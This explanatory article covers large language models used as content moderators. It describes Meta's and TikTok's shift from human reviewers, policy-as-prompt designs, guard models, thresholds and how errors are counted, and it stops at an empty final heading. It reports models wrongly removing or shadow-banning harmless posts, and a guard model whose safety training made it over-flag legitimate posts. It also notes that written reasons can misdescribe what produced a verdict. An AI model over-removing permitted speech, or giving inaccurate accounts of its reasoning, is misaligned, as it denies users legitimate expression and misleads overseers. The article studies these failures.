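# Language models as content moderators: their wrongful removals, misses and refusals, and who checks them

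## What it means for a language model to moderate a platform

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, advertisement or account breaks a platform's rules, and acting on that decision. Large platforms have long used software for most of this work and paid reviewers for much of what the software cannot resolve. Since 2025, platforms have begun giving the reviewers' share to large language models (LLMs). LLMs, such as Google's Gemini, are trained on very large amounts of text to read and write language, and can follow written instructions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a broad shift from reviewers to LLMs in March 2026.

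Suppose a woman in an English town uploads a photograph of her councillors and writes under it, "We're coming for every last one of you on Thursday." If Thursday is polling day and she is campaigning for the opposition, this is a boast. If there is no election and she has spent months posting about where one of the councillors lives, the same sentence may well be a threat.

A post can come up for review because the platform's software scans it or another user reports it. A report does not guarantee that a person will review the post. In 2023 Meta said it used several criteria to decide which posts would get no human review, including how likely a post was to pose a serious threat and how likely it was to spread, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

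Next, a reviewer or a model compares the post with the platform's rule on threats and gives a verdict on whether it breaks the rule. The platform may then delete the post, show it to fewer people, penalise the account, or do nothing. If it acts, it should send the woman a notice saying what it did and which rule she broke, and she can appeal.

Platforms can now use an LLM at nearly every one of these points. The support assistant that Meta (2026) launched alongside its moderation plans takes reports of problem content on Facebook, helps people understand why their own content was removed and explains their options for appeal. The councillor's friend who reports the post and the woman who loses it may therefore both be dealing with a model, while another model makes the decision to remove it.

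If the post was a campaign boast and the platform deletes it, that is a wrongful removal (a false positive). If it was a threat and the platform leaves it up, that is a miss (a false negative). Older software made both errors. LLMs can also refuse, meaning they decline to give a verdict, or to answer at all, because the content triggers their safety training. Refusals result from alignment, the training and design choices that determine what a model will do, what it will decline to do and what it treats as harmful. Developers align general-purpose models largely for chat, where a model should not, for instance, help somebody write a threat, but a model used for moderation has to read threats routinely.

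### From word lists to language models

The first automated tools were crude, and some remain in use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash-matching in its short history of the field (EFF (2026)). Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known child abuse images or terrorist material, so it works well on copies but cannot detect new material. A keyword list would pass the councillors post, which contains no offensive word, and might well block a post from someone complaining that the heat is going to kill them.

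Platforms next used classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to give content a score or label in fixed categories. People mark a large number of comments as, say, threatening or not threatening, and training adjusts the model until its scores match their marks. The platform then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a post. The model learns the rule only from the labels, not from a written policy, so a platform that changes its rule has to collect new labels and train the model again.

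Platforms have used classifiers for moderation since around 2016, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). In 2017, according to EFF, Facebook still called its use of AI against violent extremist content "fairly recent." A year later, Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. When the pandemic abruptly shrank the human workforce, platforms relied much more on automation. EFF argued at the time that the new measures should be temporary, but they remained in place.

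The best-known classifier of the period was Perspective API, a free tool that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. A publisher sent it a comment and got back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1, roughly how likely the comment was to drive people out of a discussion by being rude or unreasonable. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, in which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool.

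They judge Perspective harshly. It scored a short piece of text without knowing who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, so the same words always got the same score. It scored only the first 501 characters. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic simply because it named an identity. The score did not correspond to how severe a comment was or how many readers would object to it, so every user of the tool had to choose a threshold more or less by feel. For the councillors post, Perspective would have had only the sentence itself, so no threshold could have separated the boast from the threat.

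Jigsaw will switch Perspective off on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes this to evolving AI capabilities and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". The closure is a fair marker for the end of the era when moderation software meant scoring content in fixed categories, although many platforms will keep running their own classifiers. Perspective's influence will outlast the service. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers in which developers used it to remove supposedly toxic text from LLM training data, and 61 that used it to grade LLM output. Some of its mistakes have therefore probably passed into its successors.

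An LLM adds the ability to judge a post in context. Along with the councillors post, a platform can give it the photograph, the date, the replies and the woman's earlier posts, all of which can affect the verdict. Meta says that in its early tests, one system detected a fake shop posing as a popular sporting goods store from the combination of a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Another caught an account takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, none of which, on its own, would look odd to a reviewer.

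The platform can also give the model the rule as written instructions when it judges content. With this approach, known as policy-as-prompt, a change to the rule can take effect as soon as somebody edits the text. Besides giving its moderation LLMs instructions, Meta has trained them on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The models may have learned any errors those reviewers made consistently.

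Language coverage is also growing. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. The 98 percent figure reflects which languages the systems accept and doesn't measure how well they perform in each.

Finally, an LLM can write out a reason for its verdict, while a classifier returns a number. The reason helps a user who wants to know what she did wrong and a reviewer who must check the case quickly. But it is also generated text, and it can be plausible without accurately describing what produced the verdict.

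Some companies also build guard models, which are LLMs trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Many published tests of LLM moderation include at least one guard model.

### The rollout at Meta

Meta took its first public step in January 2025, when it said it would use LLMs "to provide a second opinion on some content", as Bernard reports. By the end of May, it was saying publicly that it relied more on AI to enforce its content policies, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025).

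Meta took a large step on 19 March 2026, when it said it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. The systems are built on LLMs and the vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Thousands of contractors around the world were then reviewing posts that users had reported or Meta's software had flagged, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. Meta did not say how many contractors it would cut. It said people would still write the rules, train and evaluate the systems, and make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

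In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta also promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently performed better than its existing systems "in all of our tests". Before a model makes real decisions, Meta compares its verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers, and it keeps monitoring the model afterwards. Meta controls which posts and languages go into the tests and who decides the right answer for a post like the one about the councillors, so how strict this apparently demanding standard is in practice depends on Meta's own choices.

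Three months later, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Meta had accelerated its plans. They said that LLMs had taken over about 50 percent of human review requests, and that the company might cut human review by more than 90 percent for some types of content. Further reductions were due by the end of the year. Human reviewers still usually handled appeals. These details come from the fullest summary of the newspaper's figures, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the technology desk of a Chinese news site.

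The 50 percent is a share of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all moderation, since software was already deciding many other cases on its own. In one way that makes the figure more significant, because the posts that reach a human queue are disproportionately the ones that older software could not settle.

凤凰网科技 dates the replacement to "this year", meaning 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. Both dates are hard to reconcile with what Meta said in March. If the switch happened in 2026, Meta moved half of its human review requests to models within months of describing a change that would take years. If it happened in 2025, Meta had made much of the change before publishing the conditions for it. Meta could answer that the models passed their tests early, which may be true.

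Meta's motive is also disputed. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for the company's spending on AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites quality instead. A company can want both, but a saving that large puts pressure on whoever has to say that a model is not ready.

Meta also changed models partway through, telling employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark, according to heise. Good results with one model are weak evidence about another, though Meta says every model is tested before deployment. According to The Decoder, an insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or shadow-banned them (hid them from other users without telling the author), and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Others complained that performance measures were inadequate.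 Meta rejects the criticism.

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published a longer set of complaints from inside the company. By then Meta had cut 10 percent of its workforce, about 8,000 jobs, and reassigned another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Moderation staff described "skeleton teams" after layoffs that had shrunk some groups by half or two-thirds, as retold in bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that one employee repeatedly tried to reach particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees said that the AI systems handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule, and that users then had a harder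 time getting the mistakes corrected. One of them said that even knowing someone at Meta was little help with "a highly nuanced case".

Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone and called claims of political bias in enforcement baseless. It said that in its latest tests, the newer systems made fewer mistakes than people on average and found more violations, and that users could appeal.

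These two accounts can be compatible. Meta describes an average over a very large number of decisions, most of them presumably routine, while the employees describe the hard cases they handle. A system could do better than people on spam and scams, do worse on political speech in Turkish, and still do better overall. The staff are anonymous and give no error rate, so their testimony is limited evidence of how common the failures are. It is better evidence that the people who used to sort out difficult cases have become scarce, since employees can observe that directly.

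The same reporting cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. Some of that rise could be because more people have heard of the group, and the figures do not separate LLM decisions from others.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has said less about the kind of AI it uses, and the clearest evidence of its shift to AI is a series of layoffs. In October 2024, while planning cuts to its British moderation teams, the company said that automated technologies removed 80 percent of the violating content it took down (TBIJ, *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams*, 2024). For the second quarter of 2026, it reported removing more than 188 million videos, over 97 percent of them by automated detection (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*,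 2026). Neither figure shows how much an LLM handled.

In the summer of 2025 TikTok laid off 300 moderation staff in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany, and on 22 August another 300 in London, according to Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*. On 1 July 2026 it announced that it would cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40 percent of its staff there, mostly in the department that handles moderation and safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that 320 new posts will reduce the overall loss to about 300. In August the company said it would close its Nashville office, with 250 layoffs that affect moderation staff, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*.

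AI does not account for all of these losses. In The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), a spokesperson described the July round as a reorganisation and spoke of "centralising portions of our workforce within key operating hubs", but did not attribute the cuts to AI moderation. Some of the work is moving to cheaper countries. The kind of job at risk matters as much as the number. An open letter from the Irish tech workers' union, which Israel quotes, lists the specialists who write the rules and the language experts who know the local context. A platform would ask these people whether candidates in that town normally use phrases like "coming for every last one of you".

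### The case for automation

Platforms would still struggle to go back to human reviewers. TikTok removed 188 million videos in one quarter, or about two million a day, and that doesn't count the videos it checked and left up. A violent video can spread widely in the hours it might wait for a human reviewer. Platforms also cannot easily keep trained reviewers for every language their users write in, whereas Meta says its new systems can add capacity in any language as needed.

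Moderation also exposes people to disturbing material. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that she saw pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. EFF, which is critical of automated moderation, calls sparing people this material its primary benefit, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, also counts it among the gains. But people still have to label disturbing examples to train the models, and EFF points out that those workers face much the same conditions.

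The fair comparison for a language model is with human moderation as it has existed, which left some reported posts without any human review. Human moderation also depended heavily on contractors, including poorly paid teams in Kenya whose employer, Harrison Dupré notes, has been accused of running a sweatshop. A model does not need exceptional judgment to improve on a tired reviewer with a long queue. EFF thinks the models could in time become more precise and reduce over-removal, but says this is still uncertain.

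People have to check the models' decisions, and staff cuts make that harder because a reviewer who disagreed with the software gave the platform a sign that the software might be wrong. Meta still trains its LLMs on its reviewers' past decisions and has its most experienced reviewers test them. People outside the company have much less evidence. A woman whose post is removed knows only about that post, and a councillor who never saw a threat will not report that it stayed up. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, writes in *Algorithmic gatekeepers* that the shift to LLMs has gone ahead largely without scrutiny.

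## From a written rule to a verdict on a post

To judge the councillors post, a model needs some version of the platform's rule on threats. The platform can write the rule into the model's instructions, rely on definitions that a developer trained into the model, or supply earlier decisions for comparison. These designs differ in accuracy, cost, and whether anyone can find out afterwards which rule produced a verdict.

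### The rule as a prompt

The simplest design is policy-as-prompt, in which a general-purpose LLM judges posts against a policy written into its prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) named the approach and compared it with training a classifier. Training is slow, but it tolerates some human error because the other labels outweigh one annotator's misreading of the rule. With policy-as-prompt, the prompt itself has to include every nuance of the rule.

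Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, wrote prompts of this kind for posts on the social network Bluesky. The fullest version tells the model to act as an expert moderator, gives it Bluesky's community guidelines, the definition of each label, and the post's text and images, and asks for exactly one label and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The definition of threats covers incitement and advocacy of harm, but a note exempts hyperbole, dark humour and fiction with no clear threatening intent. Whether the campaigner's boast counts as a threat would depend on that note.

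The researchers ran the models on 1,000 random posts, 2.7 percent of which they had judged to break the rules. With only the label definitions, the models flagged far more than 2.7 percent, and adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate. Given the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a precision of 55 percent (the share of its flags that were correct) and a recall of 67 percent (the share of rule-breaking posts it caught). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached 31 and 58 percent. Bluesky's own mix of software and human moderators made no wrongful flags in the sample but caught only 12 percent of the violations. Small differences mean little here, because the sample had fewer than 30 violations and researchers, not professional moderators, decided the right answers, but the gap in recall between 12 and 67 percent is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

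Bluesky's policy is also short, at about 3,000 words by the same researchers' count, against roughly 26,000 for Meta's. Palla and colleagues cite research in which models performed worse as their input grew, well before it reached the maximum length, so a large platform can't assume that pasting in its whole rulebook will work. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues more broadly that moderation also requires deliberation, appeals and an interpretation of what a community values, none of which a prompt alone provides.

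### Guard models and their lists of harms

A guard model comes with a list of harms already trained in. Meta's researchers introduced the design in *Llama Guard* (2023) to screen conversations between people and chatbots. Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories, including violent crimes, defamation, hate and sexual content. The categories come from MLCommons, whose working group drew on industry, universities and civil society. When the model labels a text unsafe, it also outputs a category (Chance and Chang, *Policy Over Purpose*, 2026).

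A built-in list of rules spares a small forum the work of writing a policy, but a platform with its own rules gets somebody else's definitions. Majumdar and colleagues tested the newer Llama Guard 4 on posts from news outlets, universities and other verified organisations, all of which the researchers judged to break no rules. The model flagged 15 percent of them with its built-in list and 4.5 percent when the researchers replaced that list with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is built on, flagged only 2 percent under Bluesky's policy. Scout also caught 83 percent of the violations among the random posts, compared with 50 percent for Llama Guard 4. The safety training had apparently made the model worse at moderation and harder to redirect with a prompt.

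### Scores and thresholds

Some models return a number that the platform must turn into a decision. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that developers call over the internet, gives a score for each of its categories. Google's ShieldGemma does something similar, but its prompt includes the rule. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a prompt that states one principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The model's answer must begin with "Yes" or "No".

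Before it produces a word, an LLM assigns a raw score to every word it could produce next. ShieldGemma's probability of a violation comes from two of those scores:

p = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

Here "yes" and "no" are the raw scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function, which makes both numbers positive. Only the gap between the scores affects p. If "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and p is 0.60. Equal scores give 0.50. Google's full formula has two more settings that can move the result towards one half, but its developers switched both off for their published results, which leaves the version above.

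Whether 0.60 is enough to remove a post depends on what each kind of error costs. Call the cost of a wrongful removal C_wrong and the cost of a miss C_miss. If the platform removes the post, there is a chance of 1 − p that the post was innocent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If the platform leaves it up, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Removal is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

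which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Suppose the platform considers missing a threat of violence nine times as bad as wrongly removing a post. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.10, so a post that scores 0.60 comes down. For ordinary rudeness, the platform might consider a wrongful removal four times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80, so a post with the same score stays up.

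A default threshold of 0.50 gives equal weight to wrongful flags and misses, which few platforms would defend for every rule. Majumdar and colleagues used that default with Shieldstral, a small 2026 model trained to accept different policies. The model flagged 34 percent of the random Bluesky posts, and only 7 percent of those flags were correct. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags but more misses.

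The derivation also assumes that p is a true probability, so that about 60 of every 100 posts scoring 0.60 break the rule. This assumption can fail when a platform applies a model to a different mix of posts from the one the model's developers used. About 41 percent of ShieldGemma's test examples broke a rule, against 2.7 percent of the random Bluesky posts. If a model's scores were accurate on the first mix, and only the prevalence of violations changed, a score of 0.60 would correspond to a probability of about 6 percent on the second. Posts that users have reported fall somewhere in between. A platform therefore has to check its scores against a labelled sample of its own traffic before it can rely on the derived threshold.

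### Models trained to read a platform's own policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model works through the policy in writing before it labels the content. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models reproduce the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under written policies. In March 2026 the company added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

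OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the rule, and short borderline examples. Early testing suggested a best length of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, though the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. The guide also advises against words like "generally" and "usually". That is sensible advice for getting consistent labels, but it also illustrates Palla and colleagues' worry that platforms will drift towards rules that models process easily, even where the subject needs qualified rules.

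Accuracy falls a little as a developer adds policies to the prompt. OpenAI ran an internal test with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right on every one. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 percent and the smaller 43.6, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent and the much larger GPT-5 Thinking 43.2. Because of the strict marking, these scores understate how often the models are right on each policy. With five policies, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each, independently, would score about 47 percent. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its reasoning models, so a platform with a stable rule and plenty of labels may do better with a classifier.

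Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, and Samidh Chakrabarti, a former Facebook colleague, used a different method to train a smaller model, CoPE. Bernard reports that they trained it on sets of policies, together with the verdicts each policy implies for a set of examples. If one policy forbids a post and another permits it, the model can't get both verdicts right by learning a single notion of harm, so it has to use the policy it is given. Willner says CoPE is cheaper to run than the leading general-purpose models and less influenced by prior conceptions. A policy team can also test a change of wording immediately. He compares the usual way of developing policy to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". Shieldstral's results on Bluesky show that training a model to accept any policy doesn't guarantee that it will apply one well.

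### Deciding from past cases

A platform can also show the model how it decided similar cases. Bernard describes a Google system that vets social media posts for Perspectives, a carousel in search results that is unrelated to the Perspective API. The system retrieves relevant material for each judgment, and its prompt includes clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts on the topic. People check its output and feed corrections back, and the team adds examples for keywords that tend to mislead the model.

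Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, go further and base the verdict on the labels of past cases. Their system, CaseLaw, comes from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. A model first condenses each post into a short record containing its suspicious phrases word for word, its main claim and its topic. A second model converts the record into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system finds the 16 nearest matches in a library of 40,000 decided cases. Each match that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

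The team tested CaseLaw on posts about hostility between men and women, which the company's moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A rule change then altered the correct label for 20 percent of the posts. CaseLaw's average precision fell from 84.6 to 82.9 percent, while that of a model fine-tuned on the labels fell from 77.2 to 65.1 percent. Qwen 3.5, a general model given the rule in its prompt, averaged only about 50 percent before the change and 46 percent after, a discouraging result for putting a policy in the prompt when the rule is subtle and graded.

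However, the company built both the system and the test, and it reduced retraining partly by relabeling cases. If the changes were spread evenly across the data, about 8,000 cases in the library needed new labels.

Examples similar to the post being judged can also mislead a model. Majumdar and colleagues showed models ten past decisions for each label. With the most typical posts as examples, Gemini 3.5 did about as well as with the written policy, though the extra material made Google's smaller Gemma 4 more than six times slower. With the posts most similar to the new one, performance dropped sharply. Across ten models, the rate of wrongful flags on random posts rose from 13.6 percent to 28.7 percent, and many of the extra flags were for rudeness. The safe examples came from verified organisations, so a coarse joke between friends probably resembled the punished posts much more than the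 safe ones. CaseLaw's library, by contrast, holds harmless posts on the same subject as the harmful ones.

### Which cases go where

No large platform can afford to run its best model on every post. In the Bluesky tests, Gemma 4 checked about 49 posts a minute on a single high-end chip, or about 70,000 a day. Gemini 3.5 cost about one cent a post and GPT-5.6 about one and a half cents. At one cent each, checking 100 million posts a day would cost a million dollars a day.

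Platforms therefore route posts through stages. For subjects such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall, then sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of total computing power in some of its recent launches. The company's guide describes a similar arrangement with Osprey, an open-source tool that uses fixed rules for clear cases, such as keyword matches. Osprey calls gpt-oss-safeguard for ambiguous cases, and the hardest go to human reviewers.

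The first stage is the weak point because a post it clears never reaches the better model. If the first stage catches 90 percent of violations and the second catches 90 percent of those, the whole system catches 81 percent.

The cost calculation above extends to human review. Let R be the cost of having a person review a post, on the same scale as the other costs, and assume the reviewer is always right. Automatic removal then has a lower expected cost than review when (1 − p) × C_wrong is less than R, and leaving the post up has a lower expected cost than review when p × C_miss is less than R. For the rudeness rule, C_wrong is 4 and C_miss is 1. If R is 0.2, the system removes posts that score above 0.95, leaves up those below 0.20 and sends the rest to a person. If R rises to 0.8, because reviewers are scarce or expensive, the two limits meet at 0.80 and no posts go to a person.

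Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band further. By the same arithmetic, a platform can stop sending its most doubtful cases to human reviewers without changing the rule or the model, just by assigning a higher cost to reviewers' time. The same reasoning applies to sending a post to a larger model, though R is much smaller.

### How stable the verdicts are

Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different verdicts. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on playlist requests that people had typed into a music service. They rewrote the moderation policy in several styles without changing its substance. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost identical overall accuracy, 78.9 and 79.0 percent, even though they gave different answers on some of the same requests. On a platform that worked this way, punctuation in a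 policy document that users never see could affect whether a post is removed.

In the Bluesky tests, two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, kept the same verdict on 95 and 96 percent of random posts as the researchers varied the amount of policy detail. These figures are weak evidence that newer models are steadier, because nearly all of the posts were harmless and a model that called every post safe would have scored 100 percent. The verdict changed on 40 or 50 posts per thousand, which is more than the number that broke the rules. Some of these changes were improvements, since the added detail removed false alarms.

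The order of examples in a prompt can also change the answer, according to earlier research that Chance and Chang cite. A vote among past cases, as in CaseLaw, avoids this problem because the order of the cases doesn't affect the count.

Results can also vary when a model repeats the same task. Lu and colleagues had three general models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max, write the condensed record of each post five times from an identical prompt. The five closest past cases changed between runs for 7.6 to 22.6 percent of posts, depending on the model and on whether the post was harmful. These percentages count changes in the retrieved cases, not in the verdicts. Overall precision and recall moved by less than a percentage point from run to run, though individual verdicts could still have flipped in opposite directions with little effect on either measure. The company's own extraction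 model, trained for this one task, retrieved the same five cases every time.

Changing the model can change enforcement even when the rule stays the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that a single model's treatment of a single category varied over time, for reasons the researchers could not establish. It also reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differed in the topics they most often declined to discuss. The published precision and recall imply that, under Bluesky's policy, Gemini 3.5 flagged roughly 3 percent of random posts and GPT-5.6 roughly 5 percent. Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark could have had a similar effect even if nobody edited the rules.

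Some of the instability comes from the rules. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about a post, two of the Bluesky researchers independently judged which verdict was better. Their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One post told Christ, and the reader, to perform a crude sexual act. Gemma 4 classified it as intolerance and Qwen 3.5 as rudeness. The policy supports either reading, so a more consistent model's answer would be just as arbitrary.

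### Seeing and changing the rule

The designs vary widely in how much of the rule they expose. The table's entries for Llama Guard, WildGuard (a guard model from the research institute AllenAI), ShieldGemma and OpenAI's endpoint draw on Chance and Chang's audit.

| System | Where the rule is | How a platform can change it | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General LLM with a prompt | The platform's own text | Edit the text | A label, and a reason on request |
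| Llama Guard | Published hazard categories | Override them in the prompt, with limited effect | Safe or unsafe, and a category |
| WildGuard | Training data, with 13 kinds of harm | No way to do so in use | Yes-or-no flags, with no category |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Published category definitions | Choose its own threshold for the scores | A score for each category |
| ShieldGemma | A definition in the prompt | Edit the definition | A probability, with no reason |
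| gpt-oss-safeguard | The platform's own policy | Edit the policy | A label, with reasoning and rule numbers on request |
| CaseLaw | Labels on past cases | Relabel, add or remove cases | A label, with the matching cases and their stored rationales |

Chance and Chang found that only systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered. Even in those systems, adding definitions of reclaimed language changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts. A platform that can read its rule in the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily know what rule the model applied.

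Asking the model for its reasons helps only partly. OpenAI warns that the safeguard models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy they are supposed to interpret. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 to quote the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had already moderated. Forty percent of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, but a policy team would want to know which ones.

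A wrong verdict may come from the wording of the rule, the model's interpretation of it or an interaction between the two, and Palla and colleagues think it is often hard to tell which. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, like the version history programmers keep for code. To catch changes like Meta's, the log would also have to record which version of the model was running, and a platform that rents its model from another company depends on that company to announce every update.

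## How wrongful removals and misses are counted

A platform can see what it changed from a log of prompts and model versions, but it has to count errors to find out whether a change helped. Leaving refusals aside, every post falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it breaks the rules and whether the platform removes it. A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1 percent break the rules. Its system removes 80 percent of those and wrongly removes 0.1 percent of the rest.

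| | Breaks the rules | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 8,000 correct removals | 990 wrongful removals | 8,990 |
| Left up | 2,000 misses | 989,010 correctly left up | 991,010 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of posts that break the rules, here 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, here 8,000 of 8,990, or 89.0 percent. Recall is the share of violations caught, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80 percent.

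The 990 wrongful removals are about 0.1 percent of all posts but 11 percent of removals, so they can look trivial or serious depending on which total a company divides them by. An ordinary post is very unlikely to be wrongly removed, but a user whose post has been removed has roughly a one in nine chance of having broken no rule.

Precision also falls as violations become rarer. If only 0.1 percent of posts broke the rules and the system kept the same error rates, it would remove 800 posts correctly and 999 wrongly, a precision of about 44 percent. A system that works well against spam could be wrong more often than right about threats simply because threats are less common.

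### What an average can hide

Suppose the system wrongly removes 0.2 percent of one group's innocent posts, twice the usual rate, perhaps because it misreads the group's dialect. The group writes 5 percent of all posts and breaks the rules as often as everyone else. Of its 50,000 posts, the system correctly removes 400 and wrongly removes 99, so precision within the group is about 80 percent. Across the platform, wrongful removals rise from 990 to about 1,040 and precision falls from 89.0 to 88.5 percent. Hardly anyone watching the overall figure would investigate a half-point drop, which a week with less spam could also cause.

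But a gap in precision does not prove that the system treats a group worse. If the group broke the rules half as often as everyone else, and the system had its usual error rates, the system would correctly remove 200 of the group's posts and wrongly remove about 50. Precision would again be about 80 percent, even though the group's innocent posts were no more likely to be removed than anyone else's. To distinguish the two situations, an auditor needs to know what share of each group's innocent posts the platform removed. This requires a sample of both removed and remaining posts, and a way to tell who belongs to the group.

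### Finding the misses

Wrongful removals are easier to find than misses. The platform knows which posts it removed, and reviewers would find 100 mistakes by rereading about 900 of them. The misses are scattered among 991,010 posts that nobody acted on. Only about 0.2 percent of those posts are misses, so reviewers would have to read roughly 50,000 chosen at random to find 100.

User reports reveal only some of the misses. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that confirmed reports on the image-sharing platform Pinterest tracked the prevalence of violating content only weakly, partly because some users don't report harmful content they went looking for.

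Weighted sampling reduces the number of posts that reviewers need to read. Suppose a classifier marks 50,000 of the posts left up as somewhat suspicious, and these include 1,800 of the 2,000 misses. Reviewers read 2,500 of the suspicious posts and 2,500 of the other 941,010. They find about 90 misses in the suspicious group. Because they read one in 20 of those posts, each miss counts as 20, which gives an estimate of 1,800 for that group. In the larger group they will usually find one miss or none, and each counts as about 376. Over many repetitions, the estimates for both groups together average 2,000, the true number. A plain random sample of 5,000 posts would contain about 10 misses, and its estimate would typically be off by about 630, compared with about 330 for the weighted sample.

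Pinterest draws a sample like this every day. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's existing safety models, and the estimate then corrects for those unequal chances. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. Dobi and colleagues also simulated less accurate scores. The margin of error grew by up to 63 percent, but the estimates stayed centred on the right value because the score only affects which items are read, not whether they count as violations. When the score had too much influence on selection, a few low-scoring items received very large weights and dominated the result.

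Misses are still hard to count in the large group of posts that the classifier scores as unlikely to be abusive. If the classifier cannot recognise some type of abuse, those posts will be in this group. Reviewers read only a tiny fraction of it, so finding one abusive post changes the estimated number of misses by hundreds.

### Meta's figures on wrongful removals

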